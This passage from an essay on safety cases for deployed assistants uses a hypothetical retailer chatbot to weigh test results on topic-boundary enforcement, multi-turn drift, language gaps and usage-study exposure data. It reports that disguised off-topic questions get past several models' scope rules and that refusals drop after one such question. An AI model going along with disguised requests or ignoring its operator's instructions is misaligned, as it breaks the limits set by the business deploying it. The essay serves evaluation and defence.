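| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the retailer would have to measure the one it uses. The variation among models is the more lasting result. Two assistants with the same domain statement can enforce it very differently, and a model that accepts nearly every question inside the domain may also accept most questions outside it.

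Suppose the retailer receives 100,000 messages a month, of which 2,000 are off topic and undisguised. At GPT-5's rates, the assistant would answer about 32 of the off-topic messages and needlessly hand over about 930 order questions. Nearly a third of all handovers would be mistakes, which would take up staff time but do customers little harm. If all 2,000 off-topic messages were disguised, the assistant would answer about 730 of them.

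The test's percentages probably overstate how well the models perform, because they cover only clear cases. Exam questions are easy to tell apart from questions about a bank account, and Lei and colleagues kept an in-domain question only if three annotators agreed that it belonged, which would have excluded the kettle message.

Results also varied by language. Mistral (24B) accepted 73% of proper questions in English but only 49% in Hindi. GPT-OSS (120B) refused 56% of disguised questions in Hindi and 36% in English. A retailer that supports English and Spanish therefore can't base a claim about Spanish on an error rate measured in English.

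Errors within a conversation are not independent either. As a human-resources helper, Llama-3.3 refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53% after it had answered one disguised question. A retailer that tests only single messages would miss this drop, so it should check every turn and pass the conversation to a person after the first confirmed exit from the domain.

Lei and colleagues tried a simple fix, adding a sentence after each message that tells the model to return to its instructions. Llama-3.3 then refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of proper ones. But the same sentence made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reject 43% of proper questions, up from 3%. The retailer would have to test such a fix on its own model before relying on it.

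### What the retailer could claim

The domain is small enough to test thoroughly. Suppose the retailer uses these bins:

- two languages
- four kinds of request
- three ranges of length
- three results from the lookup tool (order found, no such order, tool error)

The four attributes give 2 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 72 combinations. Because wording can change a model's answer, the retailer draws 300 different messages for each combination, or 21,600 tests in total. If all 300 tests of a given combination succeed, the retailer can be 95% confident that the failure rate for that combination is at most about 1% on messages drawn in the same way. This is a far stronger claim than a driving developer could make about a million combinations of ten attributes.

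The retailer can use its own logs to account for exposure. If reviewers check a random sample of 3,000 of the roughly 97,000 conversations the assistant handled last month and find no serious error, the rate of serious errors is at most about 0.1%, or 97 a month. Because the sample is random, the retailer does not need the exposure formula. But only about one of the 3,000 conversations would be an off-topic message that slipped through, so the sample provides almost no evidence about how the assistant handles those messages. The figure could also be out of date by January, when customers return their Christmas presents.

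The retailer needs a separate claim about the most harm users could do if they look for failures. If the software's permissions restrict both tools to the customer's own account, a user who gets the assistant to ignore its instructions still cannot open another customer's orders.

Permissions do not limit what the assistant tells people. Lei and colleagues cite the Air Canada case as a warning about the liability that can follow when an assistant fails to stay within its boundary. A tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave about bereavement fares. But a question about fares is within an airline assistant's job, so even a perfect topic filter would have let it through. The retailer therefore needs to test whether answers are correct as well as whether they are on topic.

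### Usage studies as exposure data

A general assistant's developer has logs too, but outsiders have to rely on published studies. The best known is *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025). Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reused its title. The 2025 study uses a random sample of messages sent on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. Harvard D3 gives the sample as about 1.1 million conversations, while OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives 1.5 million. A language model sorted the messages into 24 topics, which the researchers grouped into broader categories.

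Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied the same topics to 202,590 conversations that 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated. They recruited the donors through a site for paid online tasks, so the sample does not represent the four countries.

| Category | Chatterji and colleagues | Roy Chowdhury and Garimella |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.3% | 28.8% |
| Writing | 28.1% | 21.5% |
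| Seeking information | 21.3% | 22.0% |

The similarity hides differences that would matter to a tester. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used software to group the conversations without fixed topics, translation between Urdu and English was the largest group in Pakistan, with 7.2% of conversations. Health and wellness was the largest in India and Brazil. The "practical guidance" category includes questions about both symptoms and religious practice, so its 28% share can't be used as a measure of exposure to medical questions.

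The labels are uncertain. Kappa is a statistic that measures agreement between labellers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the 2025 study, reports that the study's human labellers reached a kappa of only 0.46 on topic across 149 conversations. A classifier can hardly be more accurate than the human labels used to check it.

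Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared their classifiers with one author's labels on 194 conversations. Kappa was 0.82 for whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal use, but 0.55 for whether the user was asking for information, requesting a task or expressing something. The classifier found 78% of the expressive conversations, but only 35% of those it labelled expressive really were. If it labels 20% of conversations as expressive, the true share is roughly

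0.20 × 0.35 / 0.78 ≈ 0.09, or 9%

An exposure figure taken directly from the classifier would be more than double the true figure. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat their expressive shares as upper bounds.

### A moving mix

Chatterji and colleagues found that non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total in about a year, while writing fell from about a third to a quarter. Shares can change much more in smaller samples. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which uses a public dataset of chatbot conversations, reports that one topic rose from 34% of conversations in January 2025 to 60% in June.

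It is unclear whether such changes come from new users or from existing users changing their habits. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) attributes the trends in Bing Copilot data to differences between people who joined at different times. By contrast, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that existing users changed their habits, with the share of expressive conversations rising by 13.7 percentage points between each user's first three active months and last three. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) also found that people brought a wider range of topics to ChatGPT over time, including health and mental health.

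A company with a fixed group of users could reuse last year's exposure figures in its safety case if new users cause the change in what people ask, but not if the same people change what they ask. The evidence of change within users is direct enough that the company should plan to measure exposure again.

OpenAI now updates its figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), last revised on 26 October, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. In *From asking to doing* (2026), OpenAI reports that multimedia requests rose to 7.8% of messages after it released a new image tool in April, and to more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. A developer can therefore change its exposure figures by releasing a feature.

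*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) provides a method for using such figures. It weights a model's results by an "operational profile", the expected mix of tasks. Without real operating data, it bases the weights for broader groups of tasks on the sizes of test datasets, and it suggests reports of user behaviour as an alternative. The published shares would be better weights, because dataset sizes don't reflect how often people ask for each task. The shares could support a rough average failure rate for consumer use and help testers identify common uses that need more testing.

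OpenAI's figures could not support a claim about rare or deliberate harm. *Download data and methodology*, which describes an earlier release of the data, says that the sample leaves out banned users, deleted conversations and people who opted out of model training. Some of the users most likely to search for failures are therefore missing. The figures also exclude business accounts. OpenAI cuts each message to 5,000 characters before classifying it, so an instruction near the end of a long document might not affect the label.

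A small share can also be a large number of messages. Chatterji and colleagues estimated that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, when people were sending 18 billion messages a week. That is about 340 million a week. The study does not report how many of the answers were harmful.

### Removing the limits

The retailer's assistant becomes a general one if its developer removes the rules one by one. The claims do not all fail together.

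| Limit removed | Claim that fails |
|---|---|
| Kinds of request | The tests reached every permitted combination, and the assistant hands over whatever it was not designed for |
| Tools and account checks | A user who defeats the instructions can affect only their own orders |
| Languages and length | Evidence from the tested languages and lengths covers every message |

The coverage claim is the first to fail once the topic rule is removed. The developer could instead use the 53 categories that OpenAI uses to count kinds of task. With ten languages and three lengths, these give 1,590 combinations, and 300 tests of each would take 477,000 tests, which is affordable. But a category as broad as health advice would include questions about both sunscreen and overdoses, and 300 passes would show little about how the product handles overdoses. The handover claim fails at the same time because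 no topic is outside the domain any more.

The limit on harm fails next, once the assistant can send emails, run code or spend money. The developer can still restrict each tool, but has to make a new argument for each one and for what the tools can do together.

The developer can still estimate an average failure rate when it can no longer support other claims, because it can sample last month's conversations at random. However, it may struggle to decide which of them were failures. The retailer's reviewers can compare an answer with the order record, but a general assistant's reviewers have no such record for most of what people ask. In the 2025 study, human labellers agreed on the quality of an interaction only slightly more than expected by chance (kappa = 0.13).
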